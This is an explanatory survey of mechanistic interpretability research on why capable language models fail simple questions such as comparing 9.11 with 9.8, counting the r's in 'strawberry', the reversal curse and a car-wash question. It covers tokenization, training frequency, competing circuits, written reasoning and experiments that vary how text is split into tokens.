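# Mechanistic explanations for trivial failures in strong language models

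## The failures and the parts of a language model that matter here

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict how text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models write software and prove theorems, but they have also failed on questions that most literate people answer immediately. A *trivial failure* is a capable model's wrong answer to such a question.

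A mechanistic explanation traces a trivial failure to the form in which the model receives text, the effect of training, or the calculation that produced the answer. Most of the research belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers repeatedly study the same few examples.

### Three standard cases

The most famous example is a comparison of decimals. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" In some prompt formats, it answered 9.11 nearly every time. A version with 9.9 in place of 9.8 had spread on social media in July 2024, when commenters on a Chinese singing contest claimed that 13.11% of the vote was more than 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, both chose 9.11, according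 to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024).

Letter counting is another example. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that most models of the time answered 2 when asked "How many times does the letter r occur in the word 'strawberry'?" The correct answer is 3.

The remaining case concerns memory. Asked "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but asked "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", it failed to name Tom Cruise. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse*. A model trained on "A is B" fails on questions whose answer requires "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents from those same pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time. This failure has no typical wrong answer like the 2 for strawberry. In experiments with invented people,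 the right name was no more probable than a random one.

The reversal case fits the definition of a trivial failure a little loosely, because few people have heard of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. The trivial part is reversing the fact once you know it. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 infers "B is A" without difficulty if "A is B" appears in the prompt, so the trouble lies in recalling facts learned in training.

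These failures are puzzling because people expect anyone who can follow a long proof to be able to count to three. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. That Claude is much newer than the models that failed simple questions in 2024, so the contrast is not quite within a single system. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that leading models still failed slight variants of the strawberry question in November 2025. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer who helped make the decimal question famous, thought progress explained some of the surprise. Models had become so reliable, he wrote, that "the remaining errors are newly shocking to users".

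Human intuitions about difficulty may also be a poor guide to networks that solve problems differently from people. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Where a person would add and carry, the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

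### From text to an answer

The models here are transformers, a type of neural network. It helps to follow one prompt through such a network, most conveniently an unfinished sentence such as "The number of r's in strawberry is". Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used such sentences in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* because the model's next output has to be the count.

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into *tokens*, chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the network one identifying number for each, so the network never receives letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example D/EEP/SEE/K, in which four tokens stand for eight letters. A table learned in training then converts each number into an *embedding*, a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

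From here on, every token position carries a running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer of the network adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) writes the update at layer l as

xˡ = xˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

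where a is the output of the layer's attention heads and m the output of its MLP block. Nothing in this formula erases anything. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that.

The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "is". That vector starts as the embedding of "is" and contains nothing about strawberries or the letter r. *Attention heads* bring in this information by selecting earlier positions and copying something from them to the current one. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. The *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues mostly left MLP blocks out of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them. That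 omission matters for letter counting because Datta and colleagues trace much of the error to MLP blocks near the end of the network.

After the last layer, a table called the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, a step called softmax. It then outputs the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds that token to the text and starts again.

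Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the contributions of individual components to a logit also add up. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) relies on this property to measure components one at a time. (A rescaling step before the unembedding makes the sum exact only if one holds the scale fixed.)

As a toy example, suppose the logits of "3" and "2" both start at zero and only two components affect them. One adds 1.2 to the logit of "3", the right answer, and the other adds 2.0 to the logit of "2". The logit of "2" is then higher by 0.8. If these are the only two possible tokens, softmax turns this gap into a probability of 69% for "2" and 31% for "3". A model that always outputs its top token will answer "2" every time, even though one component raises the logit of "3".

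### Ways of looking inside

In a real model, researchers have to measure such pushes. The simplest way, called direct logit attribution, is to multiply a single component's output by the unembedding matrix. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the whole residual stream partway through the network. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. Applying the logit lens between the toy model's two components would give "3" the highest probability, 77%.

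The logit lens captures only a vector's direct effect on the output, not its indirect effect through later layers. It can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others in one model family and does not reliably produce sensible predictions from several others. To address this, the paper introduces the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction for each layer.

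A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the number of r's in a word, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe works on words it was not trained on, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can succeed on vectors with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses.

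To test what causes a model's behavior, researchers have to change something. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts, save part of its internal state from one run and insert it into the other. Sharkey and colleagues describe moving vectors from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" to see whether the answer shifts from Paris to Rome. Patching can identify information that differs between the two runs, but not information they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

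Datta and colleagues measure how strongly the model prefers the right count to competing answers, then score each patch by the share of the lost preference it restores. A score of zero means the patch has no effect, and a negative score means the patched component works against the right answer.

*Ablation* is a cruder method in which researchers remove a component's output, or replace it with an average, and see how the model's output changes. In the toy model, ablating the component that favours "2" changes the answer to "3", which shows that the answer "2" depended on that component. In a large network, ablation can also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, so strange output may result from that disruption and reveal little about what the component normally does.

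A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. It can reveal features nobody was looking for, such as one Sandoval found in Llama that responds to a question-and-answer format. But the rewritten vector loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation in terms of features may therefore leave out something the model relies on.

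### Four families of explanation

The oldest explanation is *tokenization*. If a model receives "strawberry" as code numbers for chunks of text, it cannot inspect the letters, and *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* gives this as the reason models miscount them. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the argument to decimals: the model receives the digits after the point as 11 in one number and 9 in the other, and 11 is larger. This second argument is weaker because the tokens still contain everything needed for the comparison, so something else must lead the model to treat the two chunks as whole numbers.

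Another family of explanations is based on *training frequency*. A system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common, even on tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, and the paper suggests that accuracy differs because 30 appears more often in ordinary text.

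The usual explanation for the reversal curse is *one-directional storage*. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" teaches the model to produce the mother's name after the son's, but does not automatically teach it the reverse. On this view, the model learns something more like a tendency to produce the second name after the first than a fact it can retrieve from either name.

The *competing-circuit* account concerns the moment of answering. A circuit is a small set of components said to carry out a behaviour. On this account, a model computes the right answer, or part of it, but other components push more strongly towards a wrong one. The toy example has this structure, and so does letter counting in small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, as Datta and colleagues describe it. Their probes read the correct count from the vector at the end of the word with more than 80% accuracy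 in most layers, although the models' answers were close to random guessing among 1, 2 and 3.

These explanations can all be true at once because they concern different things. Tokenization concerns the input, training frequency and one-directional storage concern the training, and competing circuits concern the computation. Ku and colleagues allow for this by using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Explaining a failure at one of these levels leaves questions at the other levels open.

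Several mechanisms might combine to make a model miscount the r's in "strawberry". Tokens make the letters hard to access, so the model would learn only a faint signal for the correct count. Training text makes some small numbers more likely than others, so the model would also learn a strong default answer. In the last layers, the default would outweigh the signal. No single experiment has established this whole sequence for "strawberry", but the steps are consistent with one another.

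How often a fact appears and the order in which it is stated also both matter in the reversal case. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the tendency of a few items to be very common and most to be rare. Unlike famous facts, which will appear in both orders somewhere, obscure facts may appear in only one.

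These explanations conflict when someone presents one as sufficient. Datta and colleagues used a probe to recover the letter count from the model's vectors, which would be impossible if tokenization hid the letters completely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which also receives tokens but counts letters reliably by working through a word step by step. Tokenization can still make letter counting harder, but it does not make it impossible.

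### How to judge an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Researchers can test an explanation of a trivial failure in four ways, and an explanation that passes one test may fail the next.

An explanation should at least fit the errors, including their direction and size. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5-32B tends to count 11 common words as 12 and 15 as 14, so saying that models undercount explains only the second error. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time and found that most wrong totals were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. These errors suggest that the model handles digits separately and gets one of them wrong, because an imprecise sense of quantity would produce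 near misses.

An explanation should also correctly predict how the answer changes when researchers alter the supposed cause. Repairing an error does not by itself show where the error began. In the toy model, "2" leads by 0.8, so any change that adds 1.0 to the logit of "3", wherever it is made in the network, will produce the right answer. The evidence is stronger if the reverse intervention creates the error in a run that was going well, and if the same repair works on other examples.

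*Error reproduction* is a stricter test, in which researchers run the proposed circuit without the rest of the network and check whether it gives the same wrong answers as the full model on each item. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that circuits often approximate a model's average performance on a task but approximate its behaviour on individual items poorly. In letter counting, Datta and colleagues found that the Qwen and Gemma base models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. A circuit that matched only a model's error rate would miss this difference.

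The hardest test of an explanation is to predict failures nobody has yet seen. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding a network includes being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Suppose the explanation is that the toy model's second component always adds 2.0 to "2", while the first always adds 1.2 to the correct count. Then the model should get "carrot" right and answer "2" for both "orange" and "raspberry". If the model answers "3" for "raspberry", the explanation is wrong, however well it accounted for "strawberry".

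## What deployed models still get wrong, and what written reasoning changes

By November 2025, the leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry", but it was still easy to find variants of the question that they failed. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports mistakes by ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini, all found in a single day of casual attempts. Misspelling the word with an extra r and adding a parenthesis was enough to make Gemini fail.

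Similar errors still turned up in September 2026, when a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode spelling "seventeen" correctly but insisting that it had three e's instead of four. The chatbot said it was running GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's correction that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but did not in this case. An anecdote about "ChatGPT" may therefore concern a weaker model than the name suggests.

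The best-known failure of 2026 is on a question about a car wash, which requires no work with letters or numbers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich then put the question to 53 models, ten times each, through Opper, a company that sells access to many of them (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Only five chose "drive" every time, among them Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31 others were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said drive, so it only narrowly counts as trivial.

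The evidence on decimals is thinner. In 2026, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* still gives 9.11 > 9.9 as an error of state-of-the-art models, but the example dates from 2024, and repeating it does not show that current models make the same error.

Google DeepMind has since built Humanity's First Exam, a test that measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. The best score in December 2026 was 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

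### Letter counting with reasoning off and on

Many deployed models can write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The user often does not see it. Some developers provide a setting that turns it off, so researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without it.

An appendix to *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tests this on letter counting. Six models answered five questions, 100 times each with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high. Three of the words were invented, so the models could not have memorised those answers. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 80.3% to 99.3%, but the models differed widely. The table shows correct answers out of 100 for two of the words, and how often each model spelled words out in its visible reply across all five questions.

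| Model | r's in "raspberry", off → high | w's in "waspbewwy", off → high | Replies spelling the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5 → 100 | 9 → 81 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 98 → 100 | 9 → 100 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100.0% |

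The last column explains much of the difference. With hidden reasoning off, the Claude models usually worked through the letters in the reply, so their perfect scores are weak evidence of what they can do in one step. The OpenAI models mostly replied with one short sentence. They gained the most from turning hidden reasoning on, and they then did the spelling in the hidden text.

A model asked for only the answer may still reason before giving it. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), a study of counting objects in images, used answer-only prompts with reasoning effort set to low. Gemini 3.7 Flash still generated a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens per answer, and Grok 4.20 generated 1,894. An anecdote that quotes only the prompt and reply omits this reasoning.

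### Why writing the steps helps

To count the r's in "raspberry" and give the number as its next token, a model has to recover the spelling from a few multi-letter tokens, find the r's and combine them into a count, all within a fixed number of layers. If it first writes r-a-s-p-b-e-r-r-y, each letter generally gets its own token, and attention heads can pick out the letters separately. If it also writes 1, 2 and 3 beside the r's, it no longer has to hold the count in a single vector. Each new number depends on the last number written and the next letter, and the final answer is a copy of the last number. The model also runs all its layers again for every token it writes.

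Spelling out a word and keeping count are separate benefits of written reasoning. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven open models a sequence of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. No letter was hidden inside a longer token, so spelling was not the obstacle. Even so, immediate answers were on average about as bad as guessing, judged by the probability the models gave to the right letter. The last few letters had far too much influence on the answer, and those in the middle had very little.

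When the models could reason first, all positions had nearly equal influence on the answer, as correct counting requires. The final answer's attention to the original letters still stayed concentrated at the two ends of the sequence. In the trials that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the models had gone back over the letters and written down intermediate counts, and the final answer attended partly to those counts. They conclude that reasoning builds a count that the immediate answer lacks, although the detailed evidence comes from selected trials. Practice did not substitute for reasoning, since immediate answers grew worse and more confident over ten games with feedback on each answer.

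*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of models as they count records scattered through a long passage. When models answered immediately about passages of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy across 12 pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning settings was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Certain attention heads gathered information from many records at once. Ablating them in Qwen3-8B changed the count by 54.5% on average, compared with 4.0% for randomly chosen heads from the same layers. During reasoning, heads attended mainly to the next record on the list.

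The resulting counts were also easier to tell apart. Shan and colleagues took the vector at the end of each record and guessed the record's place in the sequence by finding the position whose average vector was closest. The guess was correct for 46% of records in the original passage and 98% of records that Qwen3-8B had listed in its reasoning.

Even with a written list, missing one record makes the total wrong. If each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, the chance of a correct count is (1 − γ)ᴺ. For twenty records, that is 82% at a 1% failure rate and 36% at a 5% rate. Longer passages make each record harder to find. With reasoning on, the small model Gemma-4-E4B counted five records correctly in every 1,000-token passage but in only 43% of 20,000-token passages.

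### Counting a long list in parts

Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, traced partial counts through a model in more detail. They borrow the term "System 2" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They use "System 1" for an answer from a single pass through the network and "System 2" for a calculation spread over written tokens.

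The task is to count the items in a list such as "apple, apple, apple". The experimenters gave models either a plain list or one divided into parts by vertical bars. They asked either for the total alone or for intermediate steps as well. For a divided list, the steps were to write down the count of each part and then add the counts. Each part had 6 to 9 items for the smaller open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which could count longer lists without help.

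| List and requested answer | Qwen2.5-7B, 11–20 items | Qwen2.5-7B, 41–50 items | GPT-4o, 91–100 items | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 91–100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list, total only | 38% | 0% | 24% | 20% |
| Plain list, with steps | 45% | 0% | 26% | 60% |
| Divided list, total only | 20% | 1% | 11% | 79% |
| Divided list, with steps | 95% | 24% | 86% | 91% |

Neither the bars nor the instruction to work in steps helped Qwen or GPT-4o much on its own. The instruction lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy on plain lists of 11 to 20 items from 80% to 29%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did well on divided lists without visible steps, perhaps because it reasons before answering anyway.

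Hasani and colleagues then asked where Qwen2.5-7B stores the partial counts. They found the logit lens unreliable for numbers, so they used CountScope, a tool from *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. CountScope moves the vector at one token into a blank counting prompt and reads the number the model then gives. The count for each part appeared mainly at its last item and last comma, and it restarted after each bar. Setting the vectors at those positions to zero made the model much less likely to write the right count for that part.

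Attention heads carry these counts to the written steps. When the model writes "part 2: 4", attention peaks at the end of the second part of the list. Blocking heads one at a time showed that a head in layer 22 mattered most for this transfer, and a different head in the same layer mattered most for the final total. When producing the total, the model attends mainly to the numbers it has written and little to the original items.

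An activation-patching experiment tested this last step. The researchers took two answers, for example one with partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and another with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14), and swapped the internal vectors just before the second count in each, leaving the written text unchanged. The totals shifted towards 21 and 12, the sums expected if the 4 and the 6 had been swapped. The final sum therefore depends on vectors around the written numbers as well as on the visible digits.

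This account also helps explain why dividing the list can make immediate answers worse. If the internal count restarts at every bar, a model that must answer immediately may report the count of one part. On divided lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama3-8B's wrong totals equaled the size of the largest part. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 13%, so most of its errors need another explanation. When the models wrote out the steps, most mistakes were in the partial counts. GPT-4o got 89% of the partial counts right and added them correctly every time.

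The strategy requires someone to divide the list for the model and to know how many items it can count reliably at once. The lists also repeated one simple noun, so the experiments do not show that a model would find sensible divisions in ordinary text.

### When more writing does not help

Written reasoning can leave a failure in place or introduce one. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on questions about characters. Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The best score any model achieved at copying the text between two numbered character positions in a document of a few hundred words was 6.75%, with reasoning on.

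Written reasoning can also contain errors. Small models tested in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) still failed on long sequences when they reasoned step by step. They lost their place in the list, added items that were not in it, and described running code that they had not run.

With a real code tool, the model writes a one-line program to count the r's, a computer runs it, and the result comes back as text. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* recommends tools wherever numbers have to be reliable. The remaining risk is that the model does not call the tool, much as ChatGPT's voice mode did not pass on the "seventeen" question. A correct answer from a tool also doesn't show whether the network itself can count.

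The car-wash question is harder to fix with written reasoning than counting is. Among the models Wunderlich tested, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten and the non-reasoning version never was, but the reasoning models from some other companies did badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one might need to drive the car into the wash, then chose walking anyway. In *The Carwash Test*, the blogger chorrocks got "walk" from ChatGPT 5.4 in its extended thinking mode. A model can write down an obvious procedure for counting, but for the car-wash question it has to bring up an unstated fact and give it enough weight, and a long discussion of fuel and exercise does neither.

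In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials with a structured reasoning prompt. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products, it was correct in at most 30% of trials.

### Famous questions and fresh ones

A famous failure becomes less useful as a test because explanations of it, including the right answer, end up in later training data. Developers can also train on the question directly, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that they have done so with "strawberry". A model that has learned that "strawberry" has three r's may be no better at counting letters than before.

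Unfamiliar words can test whether a model is relying on memory. "Waspbewwy" is "raspberry" with every r changed to w, so the letter's positions and the correct answer stay the same. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 gave 95 correct answers for "raspberry" and none for "waspbewwy", as one would expect if its success with "raspberry" came from memory.

But the same model scored 99 and 90 on the two other invented words, so it does not fail on unfamiliar words in general. Changing the letters probably changes the tokens too, and repeating one question a hundred times tests only one word. Larni and colleagues tested a wider variety of strings, comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. The models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, so unfamiliarity alone evidently does not explain why these tasks are hard.

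For the car wash, the equivalent check is to change the situation so that walking becomes correct, for example by making the trip's purpose to buy a gift card. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might answer "drive" simply because it has learned a bias toward the cautious option. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp.

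Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement every time it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where it did not. The corresponding figures were 92% and 31% for GPT-5.4, and 96% and 10% for human raters. The raters' answers had also helped to select the questions, which inflates their scores. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro distinguished the two situations better than the raters did.

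Li and colleagues also varied the distance when testing seven open models. As the distance grew, the preference for walking weakened in much the same way for a car wash as for a coffee shop. The need to bring the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which was usually too small at short distances to change the answer to "drive". GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" for a car wash 100 metres away, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to get coffee. This pattern resembles the two competing pushes in the toy example, although Li and colleagues measured only the models' outputs and make no claim about the components behind them.

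### The models researchers can open

Researchers rarely test internal mechanisms in the models that made these failures famous. Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not give outsiders. Most of the studies therefore use open models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests models with up to 120 billion parameters and finds that reasoning modes let some models count further but reduce how far others can count.

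The small models that Datta and colleagues studied were close to guessing when they counted letters, whereas GPT-5.4 got "raspberry" right 95 times out of 100 without reasoning. The mechanism behind near-random answers may not explain a stronger model's occasional errors. In Hasani and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B both needed a divided list and written steps to do well, which suggests that their mechanisms may be related. But the evidence about where counts are stored and which attention heads move them comes from open models, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same patching experiment on GPT-4o.

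## Experiments that test the tokenization explanation

Researchers can test the tokenization explanation even on closed commercial models like GPT-4o, because they can choose the input text. Adding spaces or punctuation to a word changes how the tokenizer splits it without changing the question. Several groups ran such tests in 2024 and reached conflicting conclusions.

### Two splits and what they predict

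Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by *byte-pair encoding*. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Common strings get their own tokens, which saves a lot of computation. For example, GPT-4o writes "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in six tokens (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*). Writing it letter by letter would take 25 predictions, even without the spaces.

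*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". These chunks contain zero, one and two r's, but the network receives only a code number for each chunk. To add up the r's correctly, the model must have learned in training that the code for "raw" goes with one r and the code for "berry" with two. A model that had learned only that "berry" contains an r, not how many, would add 0, 1 and 1 and answer 2. This is the famous wrong answer, but the match does not prove that models arrive at it this way.

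GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, so they receive the decimal 9.11 as "9", ".", "11" and 9.8 as "9", ".", "8". The first two tokens are the same, which leaves 11 and 8 to compare. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* notes that Llama 3 also uses a three-digit scheme, so the Llama model that chose 9.11 in Sandoval's experiments split the numbers the same way. Llama 2 and Mistral give every digit its own token, and the first tokens after the point are therefore 1 and 8. If the split causes the error, Llama 2 and Mistral should make it less often.

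The tokenization explanation has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version, a model has no access to letters and can only guess. In the weak version, it has to recall each token's letters from training, which adds a step where it can go wrong. If either version is true, errors should change when the same question is split into tokens differently. The weak version also implies that separating the letters will remove only the errors caused by misremembered spelling, so a model that is bad at counting will still miscount the separated letters.

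### Changing the split

Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked models to count one letter in random strings of a's and b's. They wrote each string in four formats. The tokenizer usually merges two to four letters of a plain string into one token. Spaces or commas between the letters put each letter in a separate token, though that token may also include the space beside the letter. With quotation marks and commas, each letter is a token by itself.

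The researchers generated 1,000 strings for each range of lengths, turned off tools, and either asked for the number alone or told the model exactly which steps to write. The table gives the percentage of correct counts of the letter a, with an arrow separating the results for immediate answers from those for answers with written steps.

| Format | GPT-4o mini, 10–20 letters | GPT-4o mini, 30–40 letters | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 30–40 letters, steps only |
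|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1 → 45.7 | 6.4 → 2.0 | 50.6 |
| Spaces | 46.2 → 58.4 | 7.5 → 10.9 | 76.1 |
| Commas | 56.0 → 55.4 | 10.2 → 28.1 | 91.4 |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7 → 96.8 | 7.9 → 56.1 | 87.3 |

How the strings were split into tokens made a large difference when the models wrote out the steps. When GPT-4o mini had to answer immediately, the difference was smaller, and for long strings it almost disappeared. This fits the weak claim. Written steps record the running count, so misread tokens become the main source of error. Without the steps, the model miscounts long strings however they are tokenized.

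The direction of the errors also fits the tokenization explanation. When GPT-4o mini wrote out its steps on long plain strings, its wrong answers were always too low, as would happen if it failed to count some of the a's inside a token like "abaa". Once every letter had its own token, the extreme errors disappeared and most wrong answers were too low by one to three.

The tokenization explanation fits one result less well. For GPT-4o mini on the shorter strings, the biggest jump, from under 60% to 96.8%, is between formats that already keep the letters apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model must still have learned what a merged token such as a space plus "a" contains. But that token is also the English word "a", which a model can very probably spell. They also suggest that attention heads match identical letters more easily when the letters have nothing else attached, which seems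 more likely and has little to do with hidden spelling. Claude did best with commas alone, and the researchers suspect that the quotation marks made its written steps too long.

Singh and Strouse's experiment on addition has better controls. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0. People group digits from the right, and adding commas, as in 8,302,080, forces the models to use that split (8, 302, 080). On 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

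Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas for GPT-3.5 when put in the same places, which suggests that the commas didn't help just because the models had seen more sums written that way. Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation. They put separators into the left-to-right grouping and, in another test, added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

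The pattern of errors also suggests that the way numbers are split into tokens causes the failures. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 with the standard grouping was right 8.25% of the time when the sum had more digits than either of the numbers added, and about 94% of the time (844 of 900) when the sum was as long as one of them. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make addition harder for people. When the sum was longer than both numbers, nearly every wrong answer had the first three digits right and the fourth digit wrong.

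The fourth digit is a likely place for errors, as the sum of 8302080 and 3529456 shows. The answer is 11831536, which the model writes as the tokens 118, 315 and 36. The fourth digit, the 3 in "315", comes from adding the first groups, 830 and 352, plus a carry. The 15 comes from adding the second groups, 208 and 945. The model therefore has to assemble one token from parts of two sums. With commas, the groups in the question line up with the groups in the answer.

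GPT-3.5 also did nearly as well when it first rewrote a problem with the digits grouped from the right, so it could convert one grouping to the other when it was able to write out the conversion. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, and Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overriding the tokenizer's effect.

The addition results make it plausible that the split also causes the 9.11 error, but addition and comparison are different tasks. Feeding the digits of 9.11 to the model as separate tokens would be a better test than rewriting 9.8 as 9.80. The rewriting could fix an error caused by the split, because it replaces 8 with 80, which is larger than 11. But it would also fix the answer for a model that treats the decimals as software versions, because version 9.11 comes after 9.8 and before 9.80. Separating the digits leaves the number unchanged.

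### When separate letters do not help

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, reached the opposite conclusion about letters. They asked nine models about 500 English words: how often a letter occurred in each, whether the word contained a given substring, how long it was, and how many distinct letters it had. On questions about how often a letter occurred, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other models between 27% and 61%.

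Xu and Ma then put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. In a more direct test, they overrode the tokenizer to split the word into single-character tokens while tokenizing the rest of the question as usual. Neither method reliably helped, and some models did worse. They took this as refuting the tokenization explanation.

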